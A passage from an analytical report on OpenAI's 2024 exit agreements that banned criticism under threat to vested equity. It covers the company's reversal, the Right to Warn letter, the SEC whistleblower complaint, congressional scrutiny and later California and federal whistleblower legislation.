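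The agreements became widely known on 17 May, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation. Piper (2024), a journalist at Vox, reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI's exit papers banned criticism of the company for life and that even acknowledging them was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo had already said publicly that he gave up a large sum to leave without signing.

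OpenAI did not comment before publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The answer did not explain why the company's letter required people to sign in order to keep their units.

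### Altman's apology and the signatures

Altman apologised on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back or cancelled vested equity, and promised it would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He added that staff had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and invited any former employee worried about an old agreement to contact him.

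Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, wrote to employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month before he wrote. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

Piper's second report, published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and named the executives who had signed them. The same day, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

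Gizmodo took the leaked papers to suggest that Altman had known. His signatures prove that he formally approved the power to cancel units, but not that he had read the provision. It is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives sign many documents their lawyers prepare. The provision also does not mention criticism, so he could have read it without learning what the release contained. But his apology was specifically about the cancellation of equity, which was in the agreement he had signed. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether his signature contradicted his statement.

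In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI staff filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, declared to the court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of these practices and how involved he was in them. Markov worked at OpenAI at the time, but by 2025 he had joined its competitor Anthropic. Altman was at least careless about a document that gave OpenAI great power over its staff, but it remains disputed whether he also lied about it.

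Kwon's explanation is harder to accept. The termination letter was short, with the condition in plain English, and he had signed it as the company's senior lawyer. He may have meant that his team had only recently recognised the condition as a problem, not that nobody had known it was there.

### The release of former staff and its exceptions

On 22 May OpenAI went further than Altman's apology and told Vox it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It would contact former staff rather than leave them to approach Altman, and it sent the messages the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted the assurance that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not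 the recipient had signed.

In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Replying to the LessWrong post, Piper wrote that the exception for such agreements covered Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom came from OpenAI. The people with the most authority to criticise OpenAI's safety record may therefore still have been barred from doing so. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the message, but in every case she knew of, OpenAI released them when they asked.

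The post itself expressed more doubt. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. Some of the possible signers now worked on AI policy or safety testing, including at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. The public could not tell whether a contract was keeping them from criticising a company they were supposed to assess. The post asked former staff who were free to speak to say so publicly.

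Piper was confident that the release had reached most people. About half a dozen former employees she had already been in touch with told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed it afterwards. Nobody had told her that they were still bound, although she gave former staff a way to contact her confidentially. Her evidence is better than a count of public announcements, because most people had little reason to announce their release.

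Some signers could not easily announce that they had been released from the ban on criticism. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received a message that lifted the ban but not the secrecy clause, which, read strictly, forbade him to say that the ban had existed. He asked human resources for permission to mention it, and they agreed.

The messages also differed in their legal effect. Some released the recipient from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. The release also required both parties to sign any amendment, which, Barnes noted, made the status of an informal email unclear. Even so, after its public apology OpenAI would have found it very hard to sue someone for criticism it had said it would allow.

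The messages left OpenAI in control of tender offers. Vox asked whether OpenAI had ever used that control to shut out former employees, or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not address people who had refused to sign. Piper wanted OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

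### Whether OpenAI ever took equity back

OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled vested equity is probably true. No former employee has publicly shown that the company cancelled theirs. Kokotajlo is the clearest test case because he refused to sign the exit agreement, told people so and criticised the company. He had believed his equity was gone, but confirmed in May 2024 that he still had it.

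The statement matters less than it might seem to. If most people signed, OpenAI had few occasions to cancel anyone's equity. Kokotajlo made his decision believing he would lose most of his family's wealth, and learned only later that he had not. Anyone who signed because they feared the same loss had already stayed silent, as OpenAI wanted, before they were assured that the danger had never been real.

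The statement also does not cover every way of depriving someone of equity. OpenAI had warned at least one person in writing that it would exclude him from future sales. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI carried it out.

### What lawyers said about the terms

Vox asked four experts in employment and labour law whether the agreement and OpenAI's conduct were standard in the industry. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called threatening to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Non-disclosure agreements are common at technology companies, as both Piper and Bloomberg noted, but it was unusual to use pay that people had already earned to get them to agree not to criticise the company.

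Barnes reported legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially if the non-disparagement clause was read strictly. One argument for that view is that a promise generally binds only if the person making it receives something in return, known legally as consideration, and OpenAI was offering employees units they had already earned.

OpenAI could have argued that its staff had never owned the units unconditionally, because the equity documents they accepted already required them to sign a release when they left. The dispute would then be over whether a duty to sign "a general release" could include a lifelong ban on criticism that those documents had not mentioned. The phrase "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" supports OpenAI's position. But if it allowed the company to add any term at all, employees had agreed in advance to conditions they could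 not have known.

Federal labour law offered another possible defence. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to act together, ruled against severance agreements that broadly banned criticism and required secrecy about their terms. The ruling concerned collective rights at work, so it might not have helped a researcher who wanted to warn the public about AI. OpenAI's release expressly exempted rights under that law, which gave the company a further argument that the clause was valid.

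No court is known to have decided the question. To get a ruling, a former employee would have had to refuse or break the agreement, go to private arbitration against OpenAI, which was far richer, and risk paying the company's legal fees. The employee might have won, but OpenAI gave people seven days to decide, and few could have found a lawyer in that time who would promise a win.

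## The Right to Warn letter and the appeals to regulators and Congress

After Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached Daniel Kokotajlo and later represented him and other critics for free. Lessig was willing to consider suing OpenAI, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. The group made a public appeal first. On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the companies for four commitments. By the end of September, insiders had also taken their concerns to the SEC and the Senate.

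### The signatories

| Employer | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

The former OpenAI employees who signed by name were Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of the companies to sign by name. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, possibly because they feared retaliation.

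The letter addressed the whole industry, but 11 of its 13 signatories knew the industry mainly through OpenAI. Four signatories were current OpenAI employees, a very small part of its staff, so the letter is poor evidence of how many colleagues agreed with them. Some of the former staff had been away for a while. Ziegler, whom the Associated Press named as a co-organiser with Kokotajlo, had left in 2021.

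Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Their support gave it scientific credibility, though they could not confirm what happened inside OpenAI. Russell called it "quite brave and effective", particularly because it came from insiders.

### The case for letting staff speak

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work, and how likely various harms are. They said the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, none to share it with the public, and a strong financial reason to avoid oversight. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

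Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be causing the problem. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they focused on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The signatories added that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not solve the problem. OpenAI's nonprofit board was an obvious example, though they did not name the company. Wainwright, who left OpenAI that June, said his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned".

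The letter's argument depends on the lack of other oversight. If a law required companies to publish their test results or show them to government inspectors, the public would depend less on employees' willingness to speak. Access to secret information also doesn't guarantee that an employee judges a risk correctly, since colleagues with the same access often disagree. The signatories' case is strongest for facts that only insiders can supply, such as a failed test or a skipped review.

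The letter contains no such facts and accuses no company by name. Signatories made their sharper criticisms separately. According to VentureBeat, Kokotajlo wrote on X the same day that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but that it never did.

### The four commitments

The signatories asked each company to promise the following:

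1. It will not make or enforce agreements that ban risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise such concerns with the public as well as with those three bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
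4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The promise about criticism goes further than ending clawbacks, because "hindering any vested economic benefit" would include shutting a critic out of tender offers, which OpenAI had threatened to do to at least one former employee. But the promise covers only criticism related to risk, so a company could still ban former staff from criticizing, for example, its pay or how its executives treat people.

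The letter called for a "verifiably" anonymous channel, so staff would need a way to check that the company could not identify them, rather than trusting its word. The channel also had to reach people outside the company. An ordinary hotline run by the legal department would meet neither requirement.

The commitment on confidential information is the most radical, and the signatories attached conditions to it. They accepted that if a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first and go public only if it failed. Employees at a company without such a process would remain free to go public immediately. In both cases, employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

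In the earlier example, a tester finds that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The commitment to open criticism would let the tester say publicly that the model's safeguards were too weak, but not publish test results that were trade secrets. Under the commitment on confidential information, the tester could publish those results if the board, the regulators and the independent organisation had all failed to deal with the problem. The tester should still leave out the method for getting round the safeguards, because the public could understand the warning without it.

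This arrangement gives companies a reason to build a good channel, since having one delays publication and may prevent it. But the letter does not define an "adequate" process or say who decides when it has failed. If the board seriously investigates the tester's concern and concludes that the release was safe, the tester may still think the process has failed, while the board thinks it has worked. A company can never be sure its secrets are safe if employees decide, but the promise gives employees little protection if the company does. The independent organisation could settle such disputes, but the letter does not give it that job.

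### What the companies said

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Held also pointed to the Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous concerns, and to the new Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI did not accept or reject the commitments individually. A Google spokesperson declined to comment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*.

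Neither of the measures Held mentioned was a response to the letter. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* dates the hotline to April 2024, though the company later told senators that the hotline had started in March. Under the policy, OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. The committee consisted of Altman, three other board members and five engineering executives, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). It therefore offered little independence to an employee worried about Altman's decisions.

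Of the letter's commitments, companies came closest to meeting the one on criticism. OpenAI had already promised much of this in May, though with an exception for mutual agreements and no firm assurance about tender offers. Anthropic followed in July, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce existing ones, with exceptions such as mutual agreements. Anyone who had signed one could now say so.

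That last permission mattered because Anthropic had also kept some of its agreements secret. One person who had signed told McCandlish that the agreement had explicitly forbidden them to mention that it existed, and that Anthropic had since released them from it.

Anthropic's change began three days before the letter appeared, so the scandal over OpenAI's contracts probably explains it better than the letter does. No company is publicly known to have adopted all four commitments in reply, or to have promised not to punish staff who published confidential information as a last resort.

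### The complaint to the SEC

In the same month as the Right to Warn letter, one or more OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC about the company's agreements. On 1 July, their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, with a copy to Congress. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave Kohn's letter to the press. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported the complaint on 13 July. The complaint itself and its exhibits remain confidential.

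Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged violations. Each would break Rule 21F-17, the ban on impeding people from reporting securities violations to the SEC, in a slightly different way:

- **Waived awards.** Employees had to give up the money that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers. Congress created these awards to encourage reports, so a person who cannot collect one has less reason to take the risk.
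- **Prior consent.** Employees needed the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Asking would reveal who was about to report the company, and the company could refuse.
- **Non-disparagement without an exception.** Telling the SEC that a company has deceived its investors is plainly disparaging. Without an exception for such reports, an employee could reasonably think that the contract forbade them.
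- **Secret agreements.** Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, which would discourage them from showing the SEC the unlawful terms.

The SEC had punished other companies for similar terms. Legal Dive reported that in 2023 it fined Monolith Resources $225,000 over agreements that waived whistleblower awards, and the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million over a confidentiality requirement with no exception for SEC whistleblowers. Its cases show that a company can break the rule without acting against anyone, because an agreement that discourages reporting is enough. OpenAI's assurance that it had never cancelled anyone's equity would therefore be no defence. Correcting the agreements might not protect it either. The SEC penalised the engineering contractor KBR in its first case of this kind, in 2015, even though KBR had agreed to change its wording and contact the employees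 who had signed.

The general release that Vox published had departing staff waive money from agency claims and included a secrecy clause, which match two of the allegations. But it also let them give information to government agencies. The allegations about prior consent and missing exceptions may concern other documents, since Kohn's letter also covered employment agreements. Kohn said OpenAI had threatened employees with "severe sanctions" for breaking confidentiality and had not acknowledged their right to report to the government. Outsiders cannot check this without the exhibits.

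Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell past and current staff about the violations and their right to report, fine it for each improper agreement, and order it to repair the chilling effect. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

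Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the agency would not confirm that it had received one. As of late 2026, no SEC action over OpenAI's agreements has become public. AIWI, whose account runs into 2026, also found none. The SEC may have looked into the matter and closed it, or never opened an investigation. An SEC fine would not have given staff a right to warn anyone about a dangerous model.

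### The letters from Congress

Members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters in less than three weeks. They were responding to the exit agreements, the SEC complaint and a Washington Post report that OpenAI had hurried the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. An OpenAI representative had told the newspaper that the company "squeezed" the testing into a week. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

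Four Democratic senators and one independent, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote first, putting 12 questions to Altman in a letter dated 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research, whether it would let government agencies test its next model before release, and how staff could raise concerns. They also asked whether it would give up any other power to penalise critics, "such as the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity" in tender offers.

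Jason Kwon, who had signed the termination letters, replied for OpenAI on 31 July. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported his assurance that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones. Kwon did not answer the senators' question about stopping people from selling vested equity in tender offers. He only repeated that OpenAI would not cancel that equity.

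Kwon also said that OpenAI was keeping its 20% pledge, which he described as a commitment to safety work across the company that was never meant for one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, while Kwon referred to AI safety in general. Under his wording, OpenAI could count the testing of its current products toward the pledge. He did not say how much computing power it had allocated so far.

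On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked for copies of OpenAI's revised agreements, a list of every employee request since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. His staff had already asked for records twice in July. OpenAI had not supplied the documents about its agreements when the letter became public, according to the Press Herald's reprint of a Washington Post report, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

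OpenAI told the Post that in May it had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees." This was an overstatement, since Kwon's letter of the previous day had kept the exception for mutual agreements.

On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked OpenAI the most probing questions. Warren and Trahan (2024) asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, what had resulted, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. Those figures would have shown whether the hotline worked. They also asked which document governed if the employee handbook conflicted with a signed agreement. OpenAI cited the handbook as proof that staff could report to any government agency, but an employee who had signed a stricter contract could not safely assume that the handbook overrode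 it.

All three letters were requests without subpoenas, so OpenAI could choose what to answer. It does not appear to have published replies to Grassley or to Warren and Trahan. The known result is Kwon's letter, which put several of OpenAI's promises in writing to senators but left the question about tender offers open.

### The Senate hearing

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, heard from four witnesses, none of whom testified for OpenAI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists them as Saunders; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who advised a California technology policy group.

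In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) made one detailed allegation from his own experience. He said that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint that the company protected its models poorly. The testimony also shows how an insider can give a useful warning without revealing technical secrets, since Saunders described who could have stolen the models and for how long, but not how.

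Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI's new model, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing. He had left OpenAI in February, seven months before the hearing, so he presumably based his claim about o1 on what OpenAI had published. His judgement about testing drew on three years at the company, but he gave no example in his written statement of a test the company had cut short.

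Saunders asked Congress for a clear point of contact in government for insiders, legal protection for those who used it, and mandatory third-party testing. He attached the Right to Warn letter as an appendix.

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She was not surprised that some companies fitted their safety work to a launch date instead of delaying the launch until they met a safety standard. Her proposals included outside audits, mandatory disclosure of test results and incidents, and legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law did not cover. Toner had helped to dismiss Altman and lost her seat as a result, so she was hardly a neutral judge of OpenAI. But the board could not make the dismissal last, which supports her point about weak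 guardrails whether or not the dismissal was right.

The hearing put these accounts on the public record but did not itself lead to a federal law. Senator Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, and his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites his letter to Altman as background. AIWI described the bill as still moving through Congress.

Members of Congress were still writing to Altman in late October 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 20 House Democrats had asked him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, this time after the company had fired safety researchers.

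## The case for lasting change and the case for short-lived pressure

Congress renewed its questions to Altman in October 2026, perhaps because the 2024 disclosures had made whistleblowing at AI companies a lasting political concern, or perhaps because they had settled so little that Congress had to start again. People close to the events have argued for versions of both views, and they disagree partly because they judge success by different standards.

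### What would count as lasting

A change is lasting if it gives the company a duty that someone else can enforce, if people use it, and if it survives after the press loses interest.

OpenAI's messages to former staff in May 2024 show how a change can pass one of these tests and fail another. Some messages placed no duty on the company because they said only that it did not intend to enforce the ban on criticism. Others did place a duty on it by releasing the recipient from the ban, but a former employee might have had to enforce that release in private arbitration.

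Use is harder to judge. A hotline may receive no reports because staff don't trust it or because they have nothing to report. A law that no whistleblower has invoked may still deter retaliation. An unused hotline is stronger evidence of distrust when staff take their concerns to journalists instead, since they evidently had something to report.

OpenAI made its main concessions within days of Vox's first report, when refusing would have hurt it most. Its behavior in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence of whether the changes outlasted press attention.

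### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or protest and try to put things right, which he called voice.

Resignations can push a firm to change if it needs the people who are leaving and understands why they go. OpenAI's competitors were eager to hire safety researchers in 2024, so each one who went to Anthropic took some expertise from OpenAI and strengthened a rival. The threat of leaving can also make a complaint more persuasive, though a researcher can make that threat only before resigning. In *Listen Closely*, the historian Adelman writes that eighteenth-century European rulers began to heed bankers' complaints once the bankers could move their money abroad.

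Exit can also make things easier for a firm. Levine points out in *Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* that a monopoly may want its angriest customers to leave because they would otherwise make trouble, and that managers need not care if some employees go. Hirschman wrote that voice was "fatally weakened" when an organisation lost its most valuable members.

Many of the people at OpenAI who had argued for a commitment not to release the most dangerous systems later left. Saunders adds in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the head of the Preparedness team, which dealt with such dangers, also lost that position in unclear circumstances. These changes left fewer people who were likely to object the next time executives discussed a risky release.

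The safety researchers also left one at a time. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and he was back within days. Collective protest could evidently change the company's decisions, but staff had used it to restore a chief executive whose judgement some of the safety researchers distrusted.

Unlike a customer who gets rid of a bad car, a researcher who leaves an AI company because its systems may endanger the public still faces the risk, and so has a reason to keep protesting from outside. In a related objection to Hirschman's scheme, the political theorist Brian Barry argued that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, so a person can do both.

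OpenAI's exit agreements interfered with this combination of leaving and speaking out by attaching a penalty to speaking afterwards. A resignation that might otherwise have given the public an informed witness could instead just remove a critic from the company's meetings.

### The case that the disclosures changed things

OpenAI reversed its policy on exit agreements within five days of Vox's first report. According to Kwon, the provision threatening equity dated from 2019, so it had been in place for about five years before Vox reported on it.

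OpenAI said it had already begun correcting the paperwork. If so, it might have dropped the threat for employees leaving in the future even without publicity. But there is no public sign that it planned to release those who had already signed, and Saunders maintains that it backed down only after the agreements came to light and it faced significant pressure from inside and outside the company.

Supporters of this view also say the disclosures gave legislators something to act on. In a passage published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 organisations backing his whistleblower bill wrote that insiders' disclosures, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", had given policymakers the evidence they needed. The passage covers Silicon Valley in general, including disclosures about harm to young people online, so it does not credit OpenAI's critics alone.

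Stephen Kohn, the lawyer behind the SEC complaint, called the bill's introduction "a turning point" for transparency at AI companies, though the bill was still only a proposal. He was an interested party, since he also chaired the National Whistleblower Center, which endorsed the bill.

More insiders also became willing to take a public position. Thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter in June. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that included whistleblower protections, in September. Although supporting a bill is safer than accusing an employer, and Anthropic had already concluded that the amended bill was workable, the number of people speaking up had grown about ninefold in three months.

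### The case that OpenAI waited out the pressure

The opposing view is that OpenAI dropped the terms that embarrassed it but kept the ones that mattered. Its promise not to cancel vested equity required no change in practice if, as the company said, it had never canceled any. OpenAI kept its control over tender offers and the exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements.

The concessions also did not address the reasons the safety researchers had given for leaving. Correcting the exit papers did not provide the missing computing power or limit the chief executive's final say on safety.

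Saunders is the clearest advocate of this view among the former staff. He accuses OpenAI of keeping the agreements secret from current employees, refusing to negotiate over them, and "deflecting and minimizing" when the story broke. He could not imagine trusting an organisation that had done this to make good decisions about AGI. He saw the agreements as evidence about the character of the people in charge, which correcting the contracts could not change.

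Adelman describes the same pattern in large institutions generally. He writes that their leaders often wait for an outcry to pass and "make the right noises, but usually do nothing". Some scholars have a similar worry about disclosure laws, that a company may publish more, or let its staff say more, without acting any differently. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this as "transparency washing".

One weakness of this view is that it can make any concession look worthless. A company will rarely give up anything essential to it, so a critic can always say afterwards that whatever it kept was what mattered. Critics can avoid this by saying in advance what would satisfy them. The Right to Warn signatories did so, and no company is publicly known to have adopted all four of their commitments.

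A concession can also matter a great deal to the person who receives it when the company gives up little. The assurance that Kokotajlo would keep his equity was very valuable to his family, even if OpenAI had never intended to take it.

### The dispute within effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them regard advanced AI as a grave danger, and some took jobs at AI companies to try to make the technology safer. The departures from OpenAI intensified an argument about whether taking those jobs had been a good idea.

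Its defenders can point out that outsiders could not have given the same warnings. Saunders could describe and help improve the first draft of the Preparedness Framework only because he worked there. Kokotajlo described a 2022 incident in which Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the required approval. He believes employees developing advanced AI are best placed to guard against its dangers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

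Critics of the strategy reply that these people also helped OpenAI look responsible, because the Superalignment team's presence made the company's concern for safety more believable. On this view, OpenAI benefited for as long as the researchers stayed, and the public did not learn that the company had refused the team's requests for chips until the team was collapsing.

Saunders also objects that if the AI companies hire all the talent, nobody outside them will be able to judge what they are doing. He asked engineers to consider working for government or civil society, and planned to do so himself. He compares the companies with the Manhattan Project, and thinks many of the kind of people drawn to effective altruism would have joined it as "naive but clever technologists". He hopes he would have resigned, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did once it was clear that Hitler would not get the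 atomic bomb.

The two sides are partly describing the same people at different times. A researcher could make OpenAI look more trustworthy in 2023 and give evidence against it in 2024. Whether the evidence outweighed the earlier boost to OpenAI's reputation depends on what would have happened if such researchers had turned down the jobs. Less cautious people might have filled them, or OpenAI might have found it harder to recruit and had to offer more.

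The public evidence is also lopsided, because people who left in protest have explained what they saw, while someone who stayed and quietly talked an executive out of a bad decision would leave no public trace. The argument for having insiders as witnesses depends on their being free to speak when they leave. OpenAI's exit agreements nearly defeated that argument, and people who took jobs there as a safeguard generally did not know about the terms when they joined.

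### Tracing the disclosures into later law

Legislators passed or proposed several protections for AI whistleblowers after May 2024, but the timing does not prove that the disclosures caused them. The drafts and official analyses of the bills are better evidence of whether the disclosures played a role.

SB 1047 is the most revealing case because work on it began before the scandal. The bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether those models could cause catastrophes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, shows that the bill's 20 March version already had a whistleblower clause. The clause predated Vox's first report by more than six weeks, so the disclosures cannot have given Wiener the idea.

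The clause did become broader, however, as a comparison with the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a later text of the bill, makes clear.

| | Version of 20 March 2024 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not silence or punish an employee | The developer | The developer and its contractors and subcontractors |
| Who may receive the report | The Attorney General | The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner |
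| What the report may concern | The developer's failure to comply with the bill | Failure to comply, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm from the model |

"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The most important change was to cover such risks even when the developer had complied with the bill. The Right to Warn signatories had complained about this gap in existing law.

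The timing is consistent with their having influenced the bill. The letter appeared on 4 June. Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with three paragraphs from the letter, which it misdated by two days. The whistleblower clause was still the narrow version, but the analysis recorded Wiener's commitment to work with the committee on improving it. By August the bill included the broader protections.

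The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. The bill already had a clause in March, so she can only have helped to strengthen it. California legislators had also dealt with such contracts before. Since 2022, a state law had let workers speak about harassment and discrimination even if they had signed an NDA. Even so, a quotation from the letter, a stated motive and a matching change to the text, all within about ten weeks, are strong evidence that the disclosures led legislators to broaden the clause.

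SB 1047's broader protection against retaliation never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Broad-Cavanagh, *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*).

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which became law in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described it that March as a slimmed-down version of the vetoed SB 1047. At that stage it mainly covered whistleblower protections and a public computing platform. The disclosures may explain why Wiener kept the protections when he cut so much else. But Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them even in long letters opposing SB 1047, so they were also one of the easiest parts to keep.

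The California Legislature's *SB 53* forbids developers of the most advanced models from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting to the authorities. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 had already forbidden developers from preventing such reports, presumably including by contract, so the rule may not have begun as a response to OpenAI's exit papers, although it looks like one.

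*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested around the time of the veto, is weaker evidence of influence than its citation of the letter suggests. Bommasani and colleagues mention the letter in one sentence as an example of employees speaking up, then say policymakers "may consider" protecting reports about risks that break no law. They explain in a footnote that they deliberately left out the enforcement of whistleblower rules and non-disclosure agreements, which had caused the scandal. They published their draft on 18 March 2025, only a week before the Senate panel approved SB 53, and the final version in June. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 more probably came from the vetoed bill.

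The critics may have had more influence through the people consulted on the draft. Miles Brundage, Helen Toner and Lawrence Lessig all reviewed it. The resignations, the board crisis and the letter had helped make them prominent voices on AI policy, though each already had relevant expertise.

Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, gives restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the reason for the bill. Without the leak of OpenAI's papers, Grassley would have had much less evidence to cite. The bill's six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, included Brian Schatz, who had led the first group of senators to write to OpenAI. But Congress had not passed the bill when AIWI last described its progress, in 2026.

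California and federal legislators relied much more on OpenAI's contracts than on the researchers' warnings about AI. A senator could object to an exit agreement without deciding whether AGI was near or whether the Superalignment team had deserved more chips. The resignations drew attention to OpenAI, but the leaked documents revealed a problem that legislators knew how to address by law.

### Where the two views make different predictions

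Even a clear line from the disclosures to a statute does not show that the statute works, or that OpenAI treats its critics better. The dispute turns on four questions of fact:

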